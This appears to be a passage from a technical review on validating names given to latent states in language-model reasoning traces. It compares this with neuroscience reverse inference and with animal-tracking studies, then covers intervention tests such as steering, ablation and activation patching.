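Several of the twelve clusters became more or less common after the agent committed. For example, C11 rose by 12.8 percentage points and C5 fell by 9.8. But a cluster of text that usually comes late in a trace would become more common after commitment anyway, so Okcu and colleagues paired each commitment sentence with a sentence at a matched position in the same decision. This pairing also holds the map, the eventual move and the length of the trace constant.

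C10 made up 14.0% of commitment sentences and 5.9% of the position-matched controls. It was therefore 2.4 times as common at commitment, well above the minimum of 1.5 times suggested earlier for the name "decision". The next largest differences were 11.6% against 8.4% for C9 and 9.3% against 6.8% for C2.

If the 1,276 decisions were independent, the sampling error in the C10 difference would be about 1.2 points. They aren't fully independent, because they come from 95 trajectories, but chance is still unlikely to explain a gap of 8 points. C10 draws attention because it has the largest gap of the twelve, so that gap may be somewhat inflated. New trajectories would give a less biased estimate.

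The agent's confidence also distinguishes C10 from C11. C10 coincided with the largest average rise in the probability of the eventual move, 0.0245, compared with an average change of about 0.008 between measured points. At C11, that probability already averaged 0.933 and changed little afterwards. Naming C11 "decision" because its sentences tend to solve and answer would therefore apply the label to text that mostly follows the choice.

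C10's excess at commitment could still come from something broader. The commitment sentence is usually the one where the preferred move changes for the last time, while most control sentences contain no change at all. Only 4.59% of all sentences do. C10 might therefore mark any change of mind, and the final one might be nothing special. Okcu and colleagues compared sentences containing a change with events shuffled within the same decision, and found four clusters that were more common at changes:

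| Cluster | Any change of preferred move | Good move to bad | Bad move to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 1.65 times | 2.07 times | 1.77 times |
| C10 | 1.64 times | 1.48 times | 1.59 times |
| C9 | 1.41 times | 1.45 times | 1.44 times |
| C5 | 1.33 times | 1.26 times | 1.35 times |

A "good" move here is one that a planning program finds optimal. The table shows that these clusters are more common both when the agent replaces a bad choice with a good one and when it abandons a good choice. C6 is, if anything, more strongly associated with changes for the worse. This counts against the name "error correction", which would lead us to expect the clusters only when the choice improves. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the clusters are associated with revising a decision in general.

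The agent may sometimes try to correct an error that it hasn't made. The state would then have to be called "attempted correction", and using that name would require evidence that the agent was treating its earlier choice as a mistake. The table only shows whether the new choice was better.

An earlier change of preference in the same decision is the natural control for choosing between "commitment" and "revision" as the name for C10. If C10 is as common at those earlier changes as at the last one, "revision" is an adequate name. C10 may be more common at the last change, since its ratio is 2.4 at commitment and 1.64 at changes in general, but these ratios come from different controls and can't be compared directly.

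The spacing of the measurements limits how precise any of these names can be. Measured points are usually farther apart than the length of an average sentence, about 15 tokens, so the actual change may fall a sentence or two away from the one it is attributed to.

### Turning the frequency round

The figure of 14.0% is the share of commitment sentences that belong to C10. Anyone who sees a C10 sentence and wants to know whether the agent is committing needs the reverse, the share of C10 sentences that are commitment sentences. Bayes' rule connects the two:

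P(commitment | C10) = P(C10 | commitment) × P(commitment) / P(C10)

Okcu and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their figures allow a rough one. There were 1,276 decisions, each with one commitment point, and 153,622 sentences, so about 1 sentence in 120 is a commitment sentence. The overall frequency of C10 is missing. The calculation below assumes that it equals the 5.9% found among the matched controls:

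P(commitment | C10) ≈ 0.14 × (1/120) / 0.059 ≈ 0.02

On this assumption, only about 180 of the roughly 9,100 sentences in C10, or 2%, are commitment points. The controls come from positions where commitments typically occur, so C10 may be rarer or more common elsewhere, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. For half of C10 sentences to be commitment points, the cluster could contain only about 360 sentences, or 0.2% of all sentences.

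A monitor that paused the agent at every C10 sentence would interrupt it about seven times per decision and still miss 86% of the commitments. The label "revision" fits C10 only slightly better. If C10's rate among the shuffled events is close to its overall rate, a C10 sentence has about a 7.5% chance (1.64 × 4.59%) of containing any change of preference.

Neuroscientists call this problem reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, uses the term for concluding that a mental process is under way because a particular brain region is active. The inference isn't deductively valid, but it can provide some evidence, and how much depends on how selective the region is. If a region is active during many processes, its activity gives little reason to favour any one of them, as Poldrack later explained in terms of base rates.

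An active amygdala, for example, doesn't show that someone is afraid. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do learning, surprise and attention, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out. Researchers gave another brain region, the anterior cingulate, a functional name that turned out to be wrong for the same reason. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, early studies found that the region responds to conflict between competing thoughts, and many papers then took its activity as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that effort alone activates it too.

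The same paper warns against concluding that every reverse inference fails, and the warning seems to apply to latent states too. A C10 sentence makes commitment more likely by a factor of about 2.4, but the starting probability is very low. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that this probability depends on the task. If traces were only ten sentences long, commitments would make up 10% of sentences, and with C10's other rates unchanged, a C10 sentence would be a commitment about 21% of the time. The same name could therefore be useful on one task and nearly useless on another.

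Studying only one task also makes it hard to tell what a state's activity reflects. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* notes that in a single brain-scan study, an apparent sign of a mental process may only be a sign of the task, and proposes inferring processes from activity across many studies. Okcu and colleagues used one fixed grid layout, so C10 might partly reflect a place on that map where the agent tends to change its mind. A researcher would want to find C10 in other grids and in tasks without a grid before giving it a general name.

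### Names written by language models

Reading enough sentences to name every state takes a long time, so researchers increasingly use a language model to name them. Most of the evidence on how well this works concerns smaller units called features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature then needs a name, usually chosen by looking at the text that activates it.

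Even human experts give many features the same name. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had named in two small language models. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared a description with at least one other. They gave the description "plural nouns" to 101 features across 18 layers.

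McCann uses mutual information to measure how much is lost when a feature is identified only by its description. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the description provides 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Some of the overlap may be harmless, since a model could represent the same concept at several layers. But saying that the model uses "the plural nouns feature" doesn't identify which one. McCann expects language models to produce even more overlap, but hasn't measured it.

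The usual way of scoring such names can't detect the problem. A judge reads the name and predicts which texts will activate the feature. "Plural nouns" can score well for all 101 features because the judge never has to tell them apart.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined names that a language model had written for features of Llama 3.1 8B. One feature, named "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". It apparently detects the letters "coff", so the name fits the most obvious examples but doesn't describe the rule. Another, "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", didn't respond to the word "coffee" by itself but did respond to "cup of poison". A third had a name about climate change but was active on 96.67% of all tokens, so its activity would be almost no evidence that a text is about the climate. This is an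 extreme case of Poldrack's point about base rates.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether the names could separate five coffee features in the same layer. For each feature, they chose ten terms that suited its description, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". If the descriptions were accurate, each set of terms should have activated its own feature most strongly, but only two of the five sets did. The researchers picked their examples by hand and don't claim they are representative, so the results show how names can fail but not how often they do. They also found features whose names held up.

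A partition with twelve states is easier to name without duplicates than a dictionary with thousands of features, but the vocabulary for reasoning is also small. A language model that names one state at a time could easily call three of the twelve "evaluating options", "weighing alternatives" and "considering moves", when each name would be true of all three. Murray and colleagues therefore check all the names together. They reject any name that occurs twice or is closer in meaning to another cluster than to its own, and ask the model to try again.

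### Picking the state from its name

A better test is whether someone can use the name to find the state. Murray and colleagues showed annotators a cluster's main journals and papers and four names, three of which belonged to other clusters. When a language model had written the names, annotators chose correctly for 78% to 90% of clusters, depending on the field, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They did about as well when the names were lists of each cluster's distinctive terms, choosing correctly for 70% to 94%.

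Those scores probably overstate how well naming works in general. The wrong names came from randomly chosen clusters, many of which would have been on quite different topics. The names had also been written using the same journals and papers that were shown in the test. McCann proposes a stricter test for features, in which the judge has to tell a feature's texts from those of the most similar features. A name that fits both sets of texts equally well would score about 50%, even if it were accurate.

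For latent states, the two ideas combine easily:

1. Take a judge, either a person or a language model, who had no part in the naming.
2. Show the judge one name and four sets of five sentences from the testing half. One set comes from the named state and the others from the three states with the nearest centres, at matched positions in the trace.
3. Ask which set the name belongs to.
4. Repeat this 40 times with new sentences, and then run the same trials with the rival name.

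Guessing would give 10 correct answers on average, and 16 or more only about 3% of the time. But beating chance isn't enough to justify a name. If the judge picks the right set 24 times when given "decision" and 30 times when given "mentions a direction", the plainer name is better. And if judges keep choosing C9 when the name is meant for C10, the two states need either a shared name or better separate ones.

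Because the judge sees only text, success supports only a descriptive label. To test a predictive label, the judge would instead see how the four move probabilities changed around each sentence, with the text hidden. If C10 were named "change of preferred move", the judge would have little evidence to use. At the rates estimated above, about 32% of five-sentence sets from C10 would contain a change, compared with 21% of sets drawn from all sentences.

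## Animal studies that checked named states by observation

Biologists who track wild animals have the same naming problem, but they can sometimes check a name by watching the animal. A collar records the animal's position at regular intervals, and a biologist computes the distance between positions (the step length) and the change of direction (the turning angle). A hidden Markov model, the basic kind of switching model, then sorts the steps into a few states, which the biologist names. *Naivety dies with the calf* (2024), a study of moose, calls its two states "restricted" and "exploratory", and assumes that restricted movement reflects foraging. In a few other studies, researchers had a separate record they could use to check whether such names were wrong.

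### Caribou with cameras

Larue, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring behavioural states from tracking data with hidden Markov models*, checked model states against video from collar cameras on 81 female caribou, from one herd in Alaska and Yukon and another in Québec. Each camera filmed a nine- or ten-second clip every 20 minutes in daylight. They fitted the models to the positions alone, then compared each step's state with the clip filmed where the step began. They called the states "stationary" and "travelling" in the two-state models, and added "foraging" for medium-length steps in the three-state models.

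The best match was 73.6%, with two states and a position recorded every 20 minutes. With three states and a position every two hours, the match was about 41% in both herds.

The label "stationary" matched observed behavior well at 20-minute intervals. In the Alaskan herd's three-state model, only 0.5% of the steps in that state began with the animal travelling and 7.7% with it eating, while more than half began with it chewing cud. At the longer intervals, the share that began with eating rose above 40%, so reading "stationary" as "resting" would often have been wrong.

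The label "foraging" failed because caribou eat both while standing and while walking, so eating can produce short or long steps. The middle state contained a mixture of behaviours, which are hard for a model to separate using only step lengths and turning angles.

The interval between positions also changed what the names referred to. Larue and colleagues thinned the same tracks to one position every 60 or 120 minutes and refitted the models. On average, three-state models fitted at different intervals assigned different states to 46.0% of the positions they shared, and two-state models to 20.9%. In the Alaskan herd, an average "stationary" period in the two-state model lasted 168 minutes with 20-minute data and 760 minutes with 120-minute data, so a claim about how long caribou rest would have depended heavily on how often the collar recorded positions.

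Larue and colleagues call this a partial validation. A nine-second clip covers less than 1% of a 20-minute step, so a caribou that paused during the clip could make a correct state look wrong. They also kept the models simple to show how careless naming can mislead, so 41% isn't the best such models can do.

Even with video, researchers had to use judgement to label behaviour. A clip from the Québec herd could have several labels, and a caribou that was walking and eating counted as travelling in the two-state comparison but as foraging in the three-state one. Annotators of a model's reasoning need a similar rule for a sentence that both lists an option and checks an earlier step.

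### Terns followed by boat

*Validating hidden Markov models for seabird behavioural inference* (Akeresola, Butler and colleagues, 2024) used observations of behaviour recorded alongside the movement data. Observers in boats followed terns of four species from nine British colonies, staying 50 to 200 metres away. One person kept the bird in sight while another logged its behaviour, and the boat's GPS recorded a position every second to approximate the bird's. The researchers fitted two-state models to the boat's track and named the states "foraging" and "not foraging".

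Besides precision, they reported recall, the share of observed foraging that the model found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These five groups include the highest and lowest F1 scores in each season.

| Terns | Season | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich terns, Cockle Island | Chick-rearing | 85% | 91% | 88% |
| Arctic terns, Cemlyn Bay | Chick-rearing | 99% | 59% | 74% |
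| Arctic terns, Coquet Island | Chick-rearing | 67% | 62% | 64% |
| Roseate tern, Blue Circle | Incubation | 83% | 61% | 70% |
| Arctic terns, Isle of May | Incubation | 64% | 32% | 43% |

The abstract reports these scores as accuracy, with ranges of 71% to 87% and 54% to 70%, which leave out the Arctic terns at Coquet Island and on the Isle of May. At Cemlyn Bay, the "foraging" label was almost always right, but the model missed two-fifths of the foraging. That would be good enough for finding some feeding areas but poor for estimating how long the birds feed. On the Isle of May, the model found less than a third of the foraging. Breeding had gone badly there that year, and Akeresola and colleagues suggest that some of the birds had no eggs or chicks to return to.

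The name "foraging" matched observation reasonably well during chick-rearing. Across both seasons, the models missed 65 foraging bouts completely, but half of these lasted 13 seconds or less, and a boat following a bird may not reproduce such brief turns.

Two features of the study somewhat inflate the scores. The observers counted a bird as foraging when it flew erratically in search of food, so their definition already included the winding movement that the model detects. A record of fish caught would have been a more independent test. Akeresola and colleagues also fitted up to seven models to each group and reported the one whose probabilities best matched the observed behaviour, which would be impossible without observations. This selection probably mattered little, since the models mostly inferred similar states.

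### Deer with and without a mate

Shorter intervals improved the match in the caribou study, but they might not have helped in the following deer study. *Caution is warranted when using animal space-use and movement* (Buderman, Gingery and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a state fitted to the tracks of one sex could identify the hours a white-tailed deer spends with a potential mate.

Male and female deer in their Pennsylvania study areas wore collars that recorded a position every hour. The researchers looked for events in which a male and a female stayed within 100 metres of each other, on average, for at least two consecutive positions. They found 27, lasting about eight hours on average. A stricter definition, which also required the two deer to move at similar speeds in similar directions, reduced the count to 18. The researchers then fitted models with two and three states. If one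 state could rightly be called "with a potential mate", most hours of most events should have fallen in it.

No state passed. The models often split a single event between states, and the most common state differed from one event to the next. Using the stricter definition, or fitting the models separately to each part of the breeding season, didn't help.

Buderman and colleagues conclude that deer don't move in a consistently different way when they are with a potential mate. A male may also copy the female's movements, so his track reflects what she is doing. Recording positions more often wouldn't help if there is no difference to detect. The models may still have separated slow movement from fast movement correctly, but none of their states matched time spent with a potential mate. Similarly, if deciding doesn't consistently change a sentence's average activations, k-means can't find a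 "decision" state in those averages, however many clusters the researcher chooses.

The test is limited because nobody watched the deer, and two animals can be 80 metres apart in a forest without interacting. The sample is also small, with 27 events from 12 animals.

Some biologists now restrict the possible names before they fit a model. Bouderbala, Nicosia and Fortin (2026), in *Behavioural state inference from movement and environmental data*, start from a few biologically motivated hypotheses and require the states' movements to be distinct and to follow a stated order. This makes it harder to invent a name after seeing the result, but a state can meet both requirements and still not be the behaviour it was meant to represent.

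### The "engaged" state in mice

A name like "engaged" is harder to check than "foraging", because a camera can't film engagement. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) studied 37 mice that reported whether a visual stimulus was on the left or the right. They fitted a hidden Markov model in which each state k has its own rule for choosing:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_k · x))

Here x contains the stimulus, the previous choice and its reward, and a constant that represents a preference for one side. The weights w_k determine how much each matters in state k.

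In most mice, choices depended strongly on the stimulus in one state, which the researchers named "engaged". In the other two states, the mice had large biases to the left or the right. One mouse was right on 90% of trials in the engaged state and on about 60% in the other two. The engaged state typically lasted 24 trials, and the median mouse spent 69% of its time there. For every mouse, a rival model in which the weights drift gradually was worse at predicting choices that weren't used to fit the models. This is evidence that the states aren't just parts of one gradual change.

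The mice's higher accuracy in the engaged state is weak support for its name. The model found the states from the choices, and a state in which choices follow the stimulus will contain more correct ones. Ashwood and colleagues therefore turned to two measurements that they had left out of the fit:

- **Response times.** These were distributed differently in the engaged state and the other states for all 37 mice, and each mouse's most extreme times came from the other states.
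- **Missed trials.** In a second experiment, different mice judged how fast a light was flashing. They failed to respond in time on 21% of trials, and such failures were 3.2% more common outside the engaged state.

Finding a response-time difference in all 37 mice is less impressive than it sounds, because the statistical test detects very small differences when there are many trials. For the mouse described above, which did 5,040 trials, the test would detect a gap of about four percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. The extreme response times are better evidence, since we would expect a distracted mouse to respond very late occasionally.

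Neither measurement rules out every other possible name. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the engaged and disengaged states could reflect exploiting and exploring, or that the mice might not have finished learning the task. A mouse that is still learning might also respond slowly. Measures of arousal, such as pupil size, could help, but Ashwood and colleagues left these to later work. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024) addresses this question, using a running wheel and long gaps between trials so that the mice's arousal would vary widely.

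The name also didn't apply to the states found in people. When Ashwood and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to human choices in another visual task, they found two states with opposite biases, and the participants were fairly engaged in both.

### Keeping the record separate

A measurement can test a state's name only if the researcher didn't use that measurement to fit the model. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (2026) studies rats with a drift-diffusion model, which is normally fitted to response times as well as choices. The model's states matched those of a choice-only model better than chance. But response times can't also test the states' names if they helped define those states.

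*Unsupervised classification of Blanding's turtle (Emydoidea blandingii) behavioural states* (2024) relied on few videos, because filming the turtles without disturbing them was difficult. Experts also classified fifty 30-second segments for each animal by looking at the same sensor data the model had used. If two behaviours look alike in those data, the experts and the model can make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

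The observations also have to line up in time with the model's states. In *Baseline Activity Patterns of Two Captive Red Pandas* (2026), an observer coded behaviour every 15 seconds in 381 minutes of video, so that each minute could be paired with the model's state for that minute. The researchers had decided beforehand which level of activity each behaviour counted as. They set out to test only names like "high activity", which a good match would support.

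### What can stand in for the camera

Forced answers are the closest thing to an independent record in a language model. In the grid world, they were not much more than a sentence apart, and k-means did not use them. A boat might disturb the bird it follows, but a researcher can put the question to a copy of the run and leave the original undisturbed.

The drawback of asking a model for its answer partway through is that it has to give one, whether or not it has settled on one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* includes tests in which one saved version of a model wrote the reasoning and another had to answer from it. A correct answer shows that the problem and the text so far were enough for the second version, but not that the first had settled on an answer. Asking the same question of both the model that wrote the reasoning and a different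 model would help show how much a forced answer depends on the text alone.

Moves, tool calls and final answers are actions, so the environment can log them without anyone's interpretation. But the grid-world agent made one move for about every 120 sentences, so researchers can't tell from a move which sentence settled it. The logs are better suited to states assigned to whole turns. Researchers can also use them to test some names directly. If a coding agent has a state called "verification", they can check whether the agent tends to run a test soon after entering that state.

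Repeated runs can provide another record. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* compares how similar an agent's activations are partway through a question with how consistently it behaves over complete runs. It notes that two runs of the same length can differ, and that actions that look different can reflect similar reasoning. As with the distance between two deer, the researcher has to check what the behavioural measure means before using it to test a name.

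Response times have no good counterpart in standard language models, because these models do a similar amount of computation for every token. The nearest equivalent is the number of tokens left before the answer, though it needs controls for position. Invalid moves or malformed tool calls could serve as an equivalent of the mice's missed trials.

The reasoning text is an independent record only in a very limited sense. It can show whether a descriptive label fits, but the model computed a sentence's activations from the words of that sentence, so checking what a state does by reading the words is like checking what the turtle did by reading its sensor data. The words can also stay the same when their role changes. The hedges that Scalena and colleagues found after their commitment boundary were about as common before it. Output entropy isn't independent either, since it comes from the same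 run's final activations, and asking the model afterwards whether it was exploring just produces more text.

Video could settle whether a caribou was foraging because foraging is visible behavior. Calling a state "decision", as a functional name, also implies that the state helps cause the choice. More frequent forced answers would show more precisely when the preference changed, but they couldn't show whether the state caused the change.

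## Testing a name by intervening on the model

To test whether a state helps cause the model's choice, a researcher has to change the state while the model is running and see whether the choice changes.

### Steering, ablation and patching

The three main ways to intervene on the model all change h, the list of activations that a chosen layer computes for a chosen token. The later layers then run on the altered values.

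Steering adds a direction:

h ← h + s·r·d

Here d is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, r is the average length of h at that layer, and s sets the strength. A negative s pushes the opposite way. A researcher could get a direction for C10 by averaging the activations of C10 sentences and subtracting the average for other sentences at matched positions. If adding this direction produces the behaviour the name implies, the state is probably sufficient for that behaviour.

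Ablation removes the part of h that lies along the direction:

h ← h − (h·d) d

One way to test a name is to set the part of the network that represents the state to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for the network, so some researchers set the part to its average instead. If the behaviour the name describes disappears, the state was necessary for it. If the behaviour survives, the state may still produce it in ordinary runs, because another part of the network can sometimes take over when the state is missing.

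Patching copies activations from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on a donor input and saves its activations, then runs it on a recipient input and overwrites the activations at the chosen layer and token with the saved ones. If the recipient's answer changes to the donor's, the copied activations were enough to produce that answer. Because the network produced the copied values itself, though for a different input, they are usually closer to its normal activations than the result of adding a direction.

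A good name also needs specificity. Changing the state should change the named behaviour and leave other behaviour alone.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, ran all three kinds of test on prompts instead of activations, which makes the logic easy to follow. Two models had to choose one of six action codes, and one field in the prompt determined the right choice. Both models were always right, whether they saw the whole prompt or only that field, so the field was sufficient. In a separate test on another model, removing the field cut accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%, so it was also necessary. An irrelevant suggestion didn't change the answers. But the field contained the action code, so a model could pass by copying it. Activations don't contain the answer as text to copy, and tests on them rarely give such clear results.

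### What each name predicts

Suppose "decision" means an event, the last change in an agent's preferred action. If the agent gives left a probability of 0.40, up 0.30, right 0.20 and down 0.10, inducing a decision state should keep left ahead from then on. At another step, where up is ahead, the same intervention should keep up ahead. If it produces left both times, the direction used to induce the state represents something like "go left".

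To measure this, the researcher lets each trace run on after the intervention, collects forced answers along the way, and compares the commitment point with that of undisturbed continuations from the same prefix. The researcher should make this comparison separately for each favoured move and count positions in tokens, because steering might shorten the trace, which would shift every relative position. Ablating the state should instead delay commitment.

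An intervention could also pass the test by making the output more extreme without producing a decision. Doubling the model's scores for all four moves would raise the probability of left from 0.40 to 0.53, but the preference might shift just as much afterwards. A better test is to steer for only one sentence and check whether the preference lasts after the steering stops, as a real decision should. The text written during that sentence stays in the context and could keep the preference stable by itself, so an unsteered copy of the model should continue from the same text for comparison.

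The slot-machine games described earlier can test the name "exploration". Inducing a directed exploration state should raise the bonus that the model gives to the less-known machine, without raising the noise in its choices. Ablating the state should shrink the extra information-seeking that appears when six choices remain instead of one. Showing only that steering makes the model's output more varied does not test the name.

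### Controls

| Control | Result that would count against the name |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | They change the behaviour just as much |
| Directions for other states | C11's direction brings commitment forward as well as C10's does |
| Several strengths, with both signs | The effect doesn't grow with strength, or both signs push the same way |
| Unrelated tasks | The model gets worse at arithmetic or grammar at the strength that changes its choices |

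A single random direction isn't enough as a control, because random directions differ in their effects. The researcher should draw a few dozen and see where the effect of the state's direction ranks among theirs. Random directions can also be a weak control, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that matter. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 2,880 activations per token, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A stricter control is the difference between the averages of two arbitrary groups of sentences, rescaled to the same length.

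Interventions of equal size can also disturb the model by different amounts. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore adjust the strength of each intervention until the next-token probabilities have changed by a fixed amount, using two such amounts and both signs. A researcher who does the same for C10 and for the random directions can test whether C10's direction has a particular effect rather than only a larger one.

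The check on unrelated tasks matters most when the effect is large. Strong steering can damage a model so badly that it repeats itself, and a preference that never changes because the model is stuck would look like early commitment.

A null result needs a different control, an intervention known to work at the same layer and tokens. Without one, the researcher can't tell whether the state has no effect or the method is too weak to reveal one.

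### What changed the grid-world agent's move

Okcu and colleagues chose a promising place to intervene. They took the last 12 tokens of reasoning (or fewer, if the text was shorter) before the point where they forced an answer, and trained a probe to predict decisiveness from the activations there. They defined decisiveness as

1 − H(π) / log 4

where H(π) is the entropy of the four move probabilities. It is 0 when all four moves are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. On trajectories not used for training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual decisiveness was 0.771. A baseline that used only length reached 0.644 and one that used only position reached 0.371. The activations therefore contain information about decisiveness that length doesn't supply, though length accounts for a good deal of it.

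They then tried to change the agent's move.

| Intervention | Any change of move | Change to the intended move |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with a move | | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of equal size | | 3.6% |
| Patching a few dimensions of the window | | 0% |
| Patching the whole window | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Skipping part of one layer | up to 29.2% | none intended |

Patching the whole window carried some information about the donor's choice. It changed the answer in 25.0% of cases and produced the donor's move in 20.8%. If the changes had been spread at random over the other three moves, only about 8% of cases would have ended at the donor's move. But the 20.8% comes from the best of the layers tested. Skipping part of a layer, which carries no information about any move, changed the answer about as often as patching did, so counting every change as a success would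 have mistaken damage to the model for control over its choice.

Editing the text worked far better. Okcu and colleagues took 240 prefixes and added to each a sentence in which the model appeared to double-check and conclude that its second choice was correct. In 201 cases, the second choice was not the move the model eventually made. Among these, the model's preference switched to the second choice in 100% of cases when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

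In another test, the agent received the map from one decision and the opening part of the reasoning from another. It gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the map. This held even when the transplant was only the first tenth of a trace. Since early reasoning mostly restates the map, the agent may have been choosing sensibly for the position described in the transplanted reasoning. Telling it to disregard the mismatched reasoning moved it to the intended answer in only 1.0% of cases.

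The contrast arises partly because the two interventions differ in how much they change. A new sentence affects every layer at each of its tokens and can influence every later token. Patching 12 tokens at one layer leaves the rest of the trace untouched, and the model can still compute its old answer from that.

The failure of steering is therefore weak evidence about the state. Okcu and colleagues point out that they tested only particular layers, directions and subspaces, and that they had no direction known to steer this model. Their test also did not match the name "decision", because the direction they added was associated with which move to make, while the name is a claim about when the choice settles. A matching test would add a direction for decisiveness and measure the commitment point. None of these interventions targeted C10, so its most tempting name remains untested.

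Models that reason without words show a similar gap between text and activations. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass through a series of internal vectors before answering. Replacing these vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while replacing written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues call the early vectors causally critical, but removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Nudging an early vector in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. This shows that the vector can affect the answer, but not that it was carrying a plan, because the nudge was computed from the correct answer.

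### Readable but unused

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read from it. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B long sequences of symbols generated by a hidden Markov model and had it predict the next symbol. The ideal predictor for this task is known, and it tracks a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

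They assembled 1,024 pairs of sequences whose most probable hidden states differed, and patched one token at one layer in three increasingly narrow ways:

1. Replace all the activations with the donor's.
2. Replace only the part that lies in the few directions along which activations vary most.
3. Make the smallest change that causes a probe to read the donor's belief instead of the recipient's.

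It is sensible to start with the broadest patch and then narrow it. If replacing everything has no effect, a narrower patch shouldn't have one either, and the narrowest patch that still has an effect gives the most information about what the model uses.

At most layers, all three patches shifted the prediction towards the donor's. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the probe could already decode the belief in the first three layers, yet even the full patch failed there. OLMo-2-1B was more extreme: the probe decoded the belief well, but full patching had no effect on the prediction. Patching one token can't rule out that the model rebuilds the belief from earlier tokens, but it does show that later computation doesn't depend on that copy.

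Dai and colleagues also used patching to choose between rival accounts of what the model computes, which is close to choosing between rival names. One candidate was a "bigram" predictor, which uses only the latest symbol. A probe could easily read this predictor's output from the model on both kinds of sequence they compared. Patching that output had almost no effect when good prediction needed a long memory, but it worked nearly as well as patching the ideal belief when the latest symbol provided most of the information needed. Patching the output of a predictor that uses the last few symbols had the strongest effect across both kinds.

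So the same readable quantity can deserve a functional name on one kind of input and not on another. The equivalent test for a latent state uses pairs of steps that count as the same under one name and different under the other. For example, to separate "decision" from "high confidence", a researcher could patch between two steps with equal confidence, only one of which comes after the final change of preference.

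### Steering a list of animals

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) come closer than most to testing "exploration" by intervention. They asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many different animals as they could. People who do this tend to name several related animals in a row, such as farm animals, and then jump to another group. Psychologists compare this to an animal feeding in one patch until the food runs low and then moving on.

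Leckie and colleagues extended a standard list that assigns each animal to one or more categories. They counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. "Alligator" after "shark" is not a switch, because both are water animals, even though an alligator is also a reptile. Staying in a category counts as exploitation and switching counts as exploration. This definition is clear and repeatable, and it depends entirely on the words the model writes.

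Several findings fit the comparison with foraging. Models gave lower probabilities to the animals they named when they switched categories. Leckie and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into scores for words the model is inclined to output. They counted how many of the 25 highest-scoring words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. Switches became more likely as this count fell, with a correlation of about −0.39 in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B. In three of the four models they could test this way, the count predicted switches better than the number of animals left in the category did. Words for a category, such as "water", also scored higher before the model moved to that category.

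Steering models towards particular categories tests whether these activations have any influence. Adding a direction built from a category's animals made Gemma-2-9B name one of those animals next in up to 68% of attempts, and a direction built from a category word did so in up to 45%. The 68% came from layer 40 of 42, which is so close to the output that the intervention does little more than raise the scores of the animals' names. This result therefore doesn't reveal much about how the model chooses a category.

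The second study looked for a general direction for switching, whichever category the model switches to. It trained a classifier to distinguish switches from non-switches using activations, and tested it on categories not seen in training. This makes it unlikely that the classifier merely learned which animals tend to start a group. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was at best 0.72 for activations just before the next animal and 0.87 for activations at the animal itself. Only the lower figure bears on whether activations anticipate the switch, because at the animal itself the new name is already in the model's input.

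They turned the classifier for the earlier position into a steering direction. For most models the strength was 0.5, meaning they added a vector half as long as the average activation. Adding that much at a right angle turns an activation by about 27 degrees. The control was a random direction of the same size, made exactly perpendicular to the steering direction. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B switched on 29% of its steps. The table gives its switch rates at some of the layers tested.

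| Layer | Positive steering | Random control | Negative steering | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| 10 | 36% | 30% | 28% | 32% |
| 20 | 75% | 34% | 62% | 46% |
| 22 | 79% | 35% | 46% | 45% |
| 24 | 81% | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| 26 | 70% | 29% | 7% | 32% |
| 30 | 47% | 28% | 23% | 46% |
| 36 | 32% | 22% | 15% | 25% |
| 40 | 32% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

At layer 26, positive steering along the direction raised the switching rate to 70%, and negative steering lowered it to 7%. Both had the expected effect from layer 24 to layer 38. But between layers 14 and 22, negative steering also raised the rate, more than doubling it at layer 20. If the direction simply meant "switch", negative steering should not have made the model switch more. The most likely explanation is that steering this strongly disturbs those layers, which makes the model jump between categories.

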